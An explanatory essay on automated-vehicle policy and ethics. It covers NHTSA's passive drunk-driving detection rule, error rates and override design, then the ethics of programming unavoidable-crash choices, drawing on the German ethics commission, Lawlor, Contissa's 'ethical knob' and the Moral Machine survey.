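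Camera errors might repeatedly affect the same drivers. If a sober driver's eyelids droop because of a medical condition, her car could prevent her from driving every morning. NHTSA asked how developers could avoid burdening people with disabilities, but an average error rate doesn't show whether errors are concentrated among them. A standard should also limit how often the system may wrongly stop any one sober person from driving.

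Under one proposal in the 2023 notice, the standard would first target drivers with a BAC of 0.15 or above, and NHTSA would lower the threshold to 0.08 as sensors improved. Starting at 0.15 would avoid many mistakes near the limit and still target most of the danger, because nearly two thirds of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve a BAC of at least 0.15. It looks like a sensible way to begin, although NHTSA acknowledges that the law requires detection at 0.08.

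### A camera and police officers watch the same drivers

In *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*, Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested a driver-monitoring camera for IIHS. Thirty-six adults drove a simulator sober and at four breath alcohol levels: 0.100, 0.085, 0.070 and 0.055 grams per 210 litres of breath (the BAC numbers are roughly the same). The camera recorded measures such as eye opening, pupil size and gaze. Police officers watched videos of the same people and rated them for signs of impairment.

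The researchers scored each method by the chance that, given one random drive over the alcohol threshold and one under it, the method would rank the first higher. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. At a threshold of 0.05, the camera and the officers both scored 0.75. At 0.08, the camera scored 0.63 and the officers 0.64.

The lower scores at 0.08 are unsurprising, because the method had to separate people at 0.085 from people at 0.070. The score at 0.05 is more discouraging, because the only drives below that threshold were the sober ones, so the camera often failed to distinguish people who had drunk a fair amount from people who had drunk nothing.

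A score of 0.75 falls far short of what a car would need before it could refuse to start. If the camera's ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each group, a designer who allowed it to block only one sober driver in 1,000 would catch about 1.6% of the impaired ones. On the trip figures above, 99% of the drivers it blocked would be sober. (This calculation is not in the study.)

Matching the officers is a weak recommendation, since they judged only from videos. An officer at the roadside can also smell the driver's breath, talk to her and ask her to walk in a straight line. The order of the drives may also have affected the results. *The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance* (Brown, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar experiment in which people drove as their alcohol level fell. If the new study did the same, participants were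 probably more tired when they drove at the lower levels, which could have hidden some of the difference between levels.

The camera did better at predicting how people drove. Its measures explained 36% of the variation in lane weaving, compared with 22% for the officers' ratings. This gives some support to monitoring performance instead of alcohol. But Eichelberger and colleagues conclude that none of their models would be accurate enough without further confirmation.

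*Beyond Breathalyzers* (Stent, Gideon and colleagues, 2025) describes a short test that Toyota's researchers have tried for use before a journey. They trained models on the eye movements of 51 people, 20 of them impaired by alcohol, using ten seconds of observation. The sample is small, and a test that the driver has to take would not be passive, but it could still be useful as a second check.

### Why an impaired driver may be stopped

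As with speeding, the case for stopping a drunk driver rests mainly on Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman may be punished for being drunk on duty because he endangers people who depend on him. A drunk driver is in much the same position once she starts the car.

Mill would also allow a special legal restriction on anyone already convicted of violence while drunk. Breath-test locks for convicted drivers are a similar restriction, and NHTSA says they work. Section 24220 goes further by checking everyone, including people who have never driven after drinking. Since the check requires nothing of a sober driver, checking everyone seems acceptable as long as it almost never stops her from driving.

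Diminished competence is a separate reason to intervene. At a BAC of 0.08, NHTSA lists impaired judgement, self-control, reasoning and memory among the typical effects. The driver needs those abilities to decide whether she is fit to drive, so her confidence that she is fine is weak evidence that she is. Stopping her for her own good is therefore soft paternalism. The fact that she was sober when she chose to drink with her car parked outside is a weak objection, because few people have decided to drive home drunk when they order their first drink.

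A driver's impairment affects how much weight her override should carry. A firm push on the accelerator is decent evidence that a sober driver has made a choice, but it may only show that a drunk driver has lost her caution. If that push could cancel the system, many of the people it was designed to stop would keep driving.

Competence also varies with the task. Someone too drunk to drive can still decide to go home or stay with friends. The car has good reason to take away her control autonomy for the night, but no reason to interfere with her autonomy over ends. It should help her reach her destination another way, for example by offering to call a taxi.

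A drowsy or distracted driver is less competent too, and NHTSA's 2023 notice covers both. A distracted driver can look up when the car beeps, and a drowsy one can stop and rest, but an alert cannot make a drunk driver sober, and NHTSA fears that some drunk drivers would react to one by driving more dangerously. Diminished competence therefore justifies a car in refusing to drive only when a milder measure cannot restore it in time.

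### What the car should do next

Once the system detects impairment, it has to put the car into a safer state. NHTSA describes several options, each of which endangers different people.

| Response | Main danger | Cost to a driver who is in fact sober |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The person is stranded, or walks home along the road | A delayed or lost trip |
| Limit speed | The impaired person is still driving, and faster traffic comes up behind | A slow trip |
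| Stop in the lane | Another vehicle hits the car | Being stationary in traffic for no reason |
| Pull over | A collision during the lane change, or while parked on the shoulder | An interrupted trip |

Refusing to start is the best response where the sensors allow it. The car is stationary, so the refusal cannot itself cause a collision, and there is time for a second test. NHTSA says that refusing to start would also address the largest number of alcohol-related deaths. However, it could leave someone alone at night in bad weather. People would also try to get around it, for example by asking a sober friend to start the car and then taking the wheel, which is one reason to keep checking during the trip.

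Stopping the car is much riskier once it is moving. If motorway traffic is travelling at 110 km/h and drivers can see 150 metres ahead, they have about five seconds before they reach a car that has stopped in their lane, compared with nine seconds for one travelling at 50 km/h. Stopping in the lane therefore makes the impaired driver's car a stationary obstacle with her inside it. NHTSA also points out that she may be left somewhere she does not know.

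Limiting speed works better in a town. If alcohol has slowed the driver's reaction time to two seconds, she needs about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h, even with hard braking, but 21 metres from 30 km/h. The lower speed makes her less dangerous, but she can still run a red light or turn into a cyclist. NHTSA's version, which it calls "limp home mode", could also use adaptive cruise control to keep a long gap to the car ahead.

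The choice should also depend on whether the driver is responding. If she has passed out, nobody is steering, and even stopping in the lane is better than continuing. Some cars with Level 2 automation already do this, with the hazard lights on and the doors unlocked. If she is drunk but still steering, the car could slow down, warn her to leave the motorway and prevent a restart after she parks. Pulling over automatically would be better still, but many cars cannot check their blind spots and change lanes on their own.

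A car should need stronger evidence of impairment before it responds in a more dangerous way. A single doubtful breath reading might justify a second test before the journey, but not stopping the car on a motorway, where a false activation could kill a sober driver and anyone who crashed into her.

NHTSA is also studying a dashboard light that would tell drivers they are impaired, and it invited comments on the research until February 2026. A light could not strand anyone, and it might persuade a person who believes she is under the limit. It would do little to stop someone who knows she is drunk and drives anyway.

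### Appeals and emergencies

When a car refuses to move for a sober driver, neither ground for intervening applies, because she endangers nobody and her judgement is sound. The refusal is also overkill in Hooker's sense, because it prevents a lawful trip without preventing any wrongdoing. The only defence is that she benefits from a rule that keeps drunk drivers off the road. That is a fair answer to someone who loses ten minutes once in several years, but a poor one to a nurse who loses a shift, especially if her car keeps making the same mistake.

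Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026) quotes the complaint that the dashboard becomes "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". "Executioner" is overheated, but the complaint identifies a real gap. A driver can contest a police accusation in court, but if her car will not start at six in the morning, she needs an answer within minutes, which a court cannot give.

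The simplest appeal would be a second test of a different kind. A sober driver blocked by the passive sensor could blow into an accurate breath tester built into the car. Section 24220 requires the first detection to be passive, but its definition does not rule out an active test afterwards. If the passive sensor were 99.9% accurate and the second test cleared 99% of the sober drivers who took it, whatever caused the first test's error, the number of sober trips blocked would fall from 227 million to about 2.3 million. Repeating the same test would help less. Mouthwash fades from the breath in a few minutes, but a camera that misreads someone's eyes will probably misread them again.

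A record of each refusal would help a driver prove that her car is faulty, but insurers and the police might want it too. Consumer Reports argues that driver-monitoring sensors should work only within the car and send nothing to the manufacturer or data brokers. The driver could keep the record and release it if she made a complaint.

Emergencies are harder because the driver may really be drunk. NHTSA gives the example of a camper who has been drinking when a wildfire approaches. If she stays, she may die, and on an empty forest road she endangers few people besides herself. Her driving would be permissible under almost any ethical theory. But the car cannot verify the fire, so an override that works for her will also work for a drunk person driving home from a bar.

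A speed limit on the override would reduce the harm from misuse. At 40 km/h the camper could still outrun most fires, while the drinker at the bar would have a slow, conspicuous drive home. The car could also switch on its hazard lights and contact the emergency services whenever someone used the override, which a person in real danger would welcome. Some drunk drivers would use it anyway. If 5% of the 127 million impaired trips a year went ahead this way, there would still be more than six million, though all would be slower than now.

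## Swerving or staying on course when a crash is unavoidable

A driverless car cannot leave control to a driver. If it cannot avoid a crash, it can only stay on course and brake, or swerve and endanger someone else. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when five adults run into its lane, too close for it to stop. It can avoid them only by driving onto the pavement, where one person is standing. Its passenger is in no danger either way.

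A human driver would have no time to think about this, but engineers do. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, points out that programmers write the logic behind such a choice months or years before the crash. He gives a basic formula for comparing courses:

*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) × P(*x* | *X*).

*X* is a course the car could take, *x* is one possible outcome, *s* is the severity of that outcome, and P is the probability of *x* if the car takes course *X*. The car would choose the course with the lowest total. Goodall considers *s* the hardest part morally, because it reduces death, injury and property damage to one scale.

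We can apply the formula to the example by counting each death as 1 and ignoring injuries. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of dying if the car brakes in its lane. The person on the pavement has a 20% chance of dying if it swerves, because steering leaves the tyres less grip for braking. Staying on course results in 0.5 expected deaths and swerving in 0.2, so the car should swerve. But if braking in the lane cut the risk to each of the five to 3%, staying on course would result in only 0.15 expected deaths, so a car that minimised deaths would also stay on course.

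### What the German commission decided

Germany was the first country to write rules for such crashes into law. The process began in 2016, when the transport minister appointed fourteen people, including lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop, to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The commission published twenty rules (Ethics Commission, 2017).

Under rule 7, protecting human life takes priority over preventing any other damage. If hitting a parked van or a dog would prevent an injury to a person, the car must hit it. The Commission admitted that this could go wrong, for example if the car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should work in most cases.

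Everyone at risk in the example is human, so rule 7 does not help. Rule 9 covers choices between people, but its parts lead to different answers.

| Part of rule 9 | What it implies for the five and the one |
|---|---|
| The car may not distinguish people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition | Nothing, since only their number and position differ |
| Nobody may "offset" victims against one another | Stay on course |
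| General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" | Possibly swerve |
| People involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not | Stay on course if the five became involved by entering the road; no clear answer if all six are uninvolved |

The Commission tries to reconcile the second and third parts by looking at the choice before any crash. At that point nobody knows who the victims will be, so a rule that minimises injuries might be in everyone's interest, including that of the people who later die because of it. The Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But it adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk "to every single road user in equal measure".

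Swerving onto pavements would probably fail that condition. Imagine a city with 100,000 cautious pedestrians, who never step in front of cars, and 100,000 careless ones, who do. Ten crashes like the example happen each year, and we assume for simplicity that everyone the car hits dies.

| | Cars stay on course | Cars swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 50 | 10 |
| Yearly risk to a careless pedestrian | 1 in 2,000 | None |
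| Yearly risk to a cautious pedestrian | None | 1 in 10,000 |

Swerving saves 40 lives a year, but the cautious pedestrians bear all the risk. If everyone were equally likely to be in the road or on the pavement, each person's risk would fall from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the condition would hold.

Even then, the Commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. It follows a 2006 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state would treat innocent passengers as mere instruments if it shot down a hijacked airliner to save others.

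The Commission considers one possible exception, for cases where several lives are already under immediate threat. If the car were sliding towards all six people and could steer to hit only one, choosing the fewest deaths would seem reasonable. The members could not agree on the exception and asked for further study. It would not cover the person on the pavement, because she is in no danger until the car swerves.

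### The passenger's autonomy

The Commission's first rule bases technological development on personal autonomy, and its report states that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. The report would let people decline automation and even drive when tired. Letting people drive when tired is hard to defend under Mill's harm principle, since a tired driver endangers others.

The Commission illustrates its main worry about autonomy with the case of a car on a hillside road where children are playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer makes that choice in advance. The Commission objects that even if the choice is correct, somebody else has decided whether the person in the car lives or dies. It also fears that the state might paternalistically prescribe the correct answer.

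The rules do not settle what the car should do on the hillside. The Commission says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others, which favours keeping the passenger alive. But it also holds, as a fundamental principle, that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not, which favours the children. It does not explain whether a car that stays on course "sacrifices" the people it hits.

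### What the 2021 act left out

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which came into force in July 2021, requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it has to choose between human lives, it may not weight them by personal characteristics.

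A 2022 decree adds that the car may not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it. The rule responded to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The European Union adopted similar rules for fully automated vehicles the same year and also requires cars to take account of how vulnerable other road users are.

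The German parliament did not adopt the Commission's ban on offsetting victims or its protection for people who are not involved. One manufacturer could therefore program its cars to swerve, hitting one person on the pavement instead of five in the lane, and argue that this reduces harm, as the act requires. Another could program its cars to stay in their lane and hit the five, and point out that the act does not require it to count lives. The act gives a court little basis for preferring either design.

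### The right to life

Supporters of minimising deaths can appeal to Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The article forbids states from killing except in narrow circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights also interprets it as requiring states to take reasonable precautions against deadly risks, including those on the roads.

On this argument, a government that knows such crashes will happen must justify whatever rule it adopts. A ban on swerving would let five people die whom the car could have saved. Choosing at random would lead to more deaths overall than always protecting the larger group, and having no rule would leave the decision to manufacturers. A rule that minimises deaths also needs a justification, because the state would share responsibility for the death on the pavement, and the justification is that fewer people die.

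On this argument, road crashes also differ from the case of the hijacked airliner, because shooting down a plane kills its passengers for certain, whereas a car that swerves usually moves a risk from some people to others. Road users who did not know whether they would be in the larger or the smaller group would have good reason to prefer a rule that protected the larger one.

That last step is weak in the example, because careful people know that they are more likely to be on the pavement. The case law also offers limited support. After the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, the European Court accepted the decision to use a potentially lethal gas against the hostage-takers, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. But the gas was meant to save the people it endangered, while swerving does not benefit the pedestrian. Article 2 probably permits a government to minimise deaths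 in this way without requiring it to.

### Lawlor's case against swerving

The philosopher Rob Lawlor thinks that a car should not swerve in the example, even though more people will die. His starting point is a well-known thought experiment, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts for the sake of argument that the bystander may divert it. He then asks why a car should be different. His argument has three premises:

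1. People are in a safe space as long as they are not somewhere they should not be. Pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands are the clearest examples.
2. A safe space limits what a car may do to reduce casualties, even if respecting the limit costs lives.
3. Swerving in cases like this would impose more than a negligible risk on someone in a safe space.

The car should therefore brake and keep to its lane, unless it can swerve without endangering anyone else. Lawlor can treat this case differently from the trolley case because the trolley tracks have no equivalent of the strong rule against driving on the pavement.

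Lawlor's own version of the example has a seventh person, who ran first and has already reached the empty lane on the far side. The others followed her without looking properly. If the car swerved into her to save the five, she would die because of their mistake, although she had judged the gap correctly. Lawlor considers her to be in a safe space too.

Lawlor avoids the simpler argument that people who run into the road are to blame for the danger, because a car cannot tell whether someone ran into its path or was blown there by the wind. The argument also fails when a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light and the car can miss them only by hitting a cyclist in the next lane. The passenger has done nothing wrong, but Lawlor thinks the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping her safe, while the car's job was to stay out of the cycle lane.

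The inside of a car driving legally is also a safe space, so the car should not drive off a cliff to save people who have run in front of it. Nor should it drive into the path of a stray vehicle to shield pedestrians who are about to be hit. Safe spaces limit where a car may go, but the car does not have to make them as safe as possible.

### Objections to staying on course

The most direct objection to Lawlor's rule is that it lets more people die, so even self-interested people should reject it. He replies that an average gain does not benefit everyone, as the figures for the imaginary city show. A rule against swerving also gives people more control over their own safety, since a car will not turn towards them because of someone else's recklessness. He adds that people might take more care if their safety depended more on their own behaviour. This effect is probably small, because people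 already have a strong reason not to run in front of cars.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) challenges any defence of staying on course that relies on the difference between doing and allowing harm. That difference may excuse a human driver who fails to swerve, but a programmer who sets the car in advance to stay on course deliberately chooses for five people to die instead of one. Lawlor can largely accept this, since his argument depends on where people are and not on whether the car acts.

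Lawlor faces a more serious problem when the five are on a pedestrian crossing and the car cannot stop, for example because its brakes have failed. The five are then in a safe space, just like the person on the pavement, so the car will enter a safe space whether it swerves or stays on course. Lawlor would still have it stay on course, but his premises no longer support that answer.

Lawlor's rule is also very strict about small risks. He imagines a truck suddenly appearing in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, there is a 90% chance of a collision, in which each passenger has a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of dying. Assuming that swerving is safe for the passengers, the expected deaths are 1.8 if the car stays on course and 0.01 if it swerves, but Lawlor would still not let it swerve. He says that a negligible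 risk must be far below 1% but does not say how far.

He defends this by comparing the car with a surgeon who could save five patients through a procedure that has a 1% chance of killing a healthy man who has not agreed to it. Most people would forbid the operation. But the surgeon needs the man's body to save the others, whereas the car's passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty, which weakens the comparison considerably. Lawlor's limit is more convincing when swerving would very probably kill the pedestrian than when it would almost certainly miss her.

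### Asking the passenger

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Canada, asks who should make these choices. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he imagines a passenger in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road. A child trips in front of a narrow tunnel, and the car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger.

Millar thinks this problem has no right answer, so any answer designers build into every car will be arbitrary. The passenger faces a decision about the end of her life, and doctors leave such decisions to the patient. He calls designers' deciding for her "paternalism by design". He accepts that a car cannot ask about everything. Doctors seek explicit consent only for sufficiently serious decisions, and he wants designers to apply a similar test.

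A designer acts paternalistically if he has the car protect a passenger who would rather die than kill a child, because he overrules her for her own good. If he has the car hit a wall against her wishes to save the child, he may still wrong her, but this isn't paternalism because he overrules her for the child's good.

The medical comparison has a similar limit. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who tells the car to protect her no matter what risks someone else's. Respect for autonomy gives the passenger a strong claim to have the car hit the wall, but a much weaker claim to have it kill the child, who has not agreed to the risk.

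### A knob for the passenger's ethics

Contissa and colleagues propose a way to let passengers choose. Their "ethical knob" has an altruistic setting, which favours other people, an impartial one and an egoistic one, which favours the passenger. In a more precise version, the passenger gives her own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and each other person's life gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of that person's death and chooses the course with the lower result. With one passenger and one other person, it therefore swerves only if

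*x* × P(passenger dies if it swerves) < (1 − *x*) × P(other person dies if it stays on course).

The table uses Contissa and colleagues' own examples.

| Weight on passenger | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Other person's risk if it stays | Weighted comparison | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 against 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 against 0.28 | Stays |
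| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 against 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 against 0.05 | Stays |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 against 0.01 | Stays |

In the last row, the car is certain to kill someone to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow this. They leave legislators or courts to decide how selfish a setting may be, and suggest that passengers who choose selfish settings should at least pay more for insurance.

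Their case for the knob is partly legal. A driver who kills someone to save her own life can often plead necessity, but a programmer who is in no danger might not be able to. If the passenger sets the knob, the plea may be available again, because her life was at stake and she made the decision. The manufacturer would still be liable if the knob allowed an unlawful setting. Under the German decree, any setting that favours the passenger over people outside the car would presumably be unlawful.

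Although Contissa and colleagues emphasise choice, their knob lets a passenger decide only how much her own life counts. It makes no difference to the five people in the lane and the one on the pavement, because the passenger is safe either way. In such cases Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths, so it would swerve. A passenger who agreed with Lawlor could not choose to keep the car off the pavement.

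### The case for one compulsory setting

The philosophers Gogoll and Müller argue that passengers would be better off if they could not choose how their car responds to an unavoidable crash, because the choice creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each passenger gains by choosing a setting that puts their own safety first, whatever everyone else does, but everyone is at greater risk when all of them choose it.

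Suppose a person's yearly risk of dying in such crashes is 4 in a million if every car is impartial. Switching her own car to egoistic lowers her risk by 1 in a million. If everyone else switches, her risk rises by 3 in a million, because she will sometimes be the pedestrian or the person in the other car.

| Her risk per million | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is egoistic |
|---|---|---|
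| She is impartial | 4 | 7 |
| She is egoistic | 3 | 6 |

The egoistic setting is safer for her in every column. But if everyone chooses it, they each face a risk of 6 in a million instead of 4. A law that made every car impartial would therefore be in each person's interest, and Gogoll and Müller conclude that a compulsory setting should minimise the risk of harm to people in traffic.

Contissa and colleagues report three online surveys from 2015 that found, roughly, that people approved of cars that minimised deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Most also seemed to oppose a law requiring cars to minimise deaths.

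The argument assumes that people are in danger from other cars about as often as they benefit from their own. For someone who nearly always travels by car and seldom walks, her own egoistic setting might lower her risk by 1 in a million, while other people's egoistic settings raise it by only 0.5 in a million. Her total risk would be 3.5 in a million if everyone were egoistic and 4 in a million if everyone were impartial, so she would have no selfish reason to support a law requiring the impartial setting. People who walk or cycle benefit most from the law, and some of them will never own such a car. Fairness to them is a better argument for a compulsory setting than the self-interest of motorists.

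A compulsory setting could also backfire if people refused to buy the cars. Suppose automated cars save 50 lives a year for every million people who use them instead of driving themselves. In the table, the impartial setting saves another 2. If more than 4% of those people kept driving themselves because they disliked the setting, the law would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knows whether that many would refuse, and people might stop worrying about the setting once they learned how rarely it mattered.

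*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects personal and compulsory ethics settings on both deontological and utilitarian grounds. Leaving out these settings would avoid arguments about whose values to install. But the car's makers would still have to choose how it responds when five people run in front of it, even if it only brakes in a straight line, and they are responsible for that choice too.

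### What the public prefers

The online Moral Machine survey is the largest source of evidence on public opinion. Participants saw pairs of crashes and chose which one the car should cause. *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* (Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez) reports that by 2018 the survey had collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

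Participants in the Moral Machine experiment slightly preferred the car to stay on course, other things being equal, but this was the weakest of the nine preferences the researchers measured. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Most participants would therefore probably want a car to swerve away from five people if it would hit fewer by swerving.

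The survey's results are a poor basis for a rule about pavements. The participants were volunteers, and they were told exactly who would die, which no car can know. German law also forbids a car to follow their preference for sparing the young. Lawlor adds that a first reaction to a case is only the start of moral argument, and that people who had thought about safe spaces such as pavements might answer differently.

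Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues object to treating these questions as moral dilemmas. A driver who has to choose between two victims faces a moral question about what she should do, but they consider how a society should program its cars a political question about what its members want to achieve together and how. They would also treat whether passengers may change their cars' settings as a political question. Their view supports leaving these decisions to legislators instead of manufacturers or individual buyers. However, it does not settle what legislators should decide, and a majority who travel by car could still vote to put more of the risk on people who walk.

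Krügel surveyed a representative sample of Germans about risks instead of certain deaths, showing them interactive pictures of traffic situations and asking how an automated car should drive. Their answers differed significantly from a policy of only avoiding collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to protect other road users. If people behave as they answered, the conflict between selfish and impartial settings may be milder in ordinary traffic than in the tunnel.

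Cars distribute risk among road users on every journey. Suppose an automated car passes a cyclist while a lorry comes the other way. Moving 30 centimetres towards the lorry might lower the cyclist's risk of death from 3 to 1 in 100 million and raise the passenger's from 1 to 2 in 100 million. Over a billion such passes, 20 fewer cyclists and 10 more passengers would die. Even Lawlor could allow the move, because each risk is probably negligible. But the choice of lane position would determine who dies in far more crashes than any rule about swerving onto a pavement.
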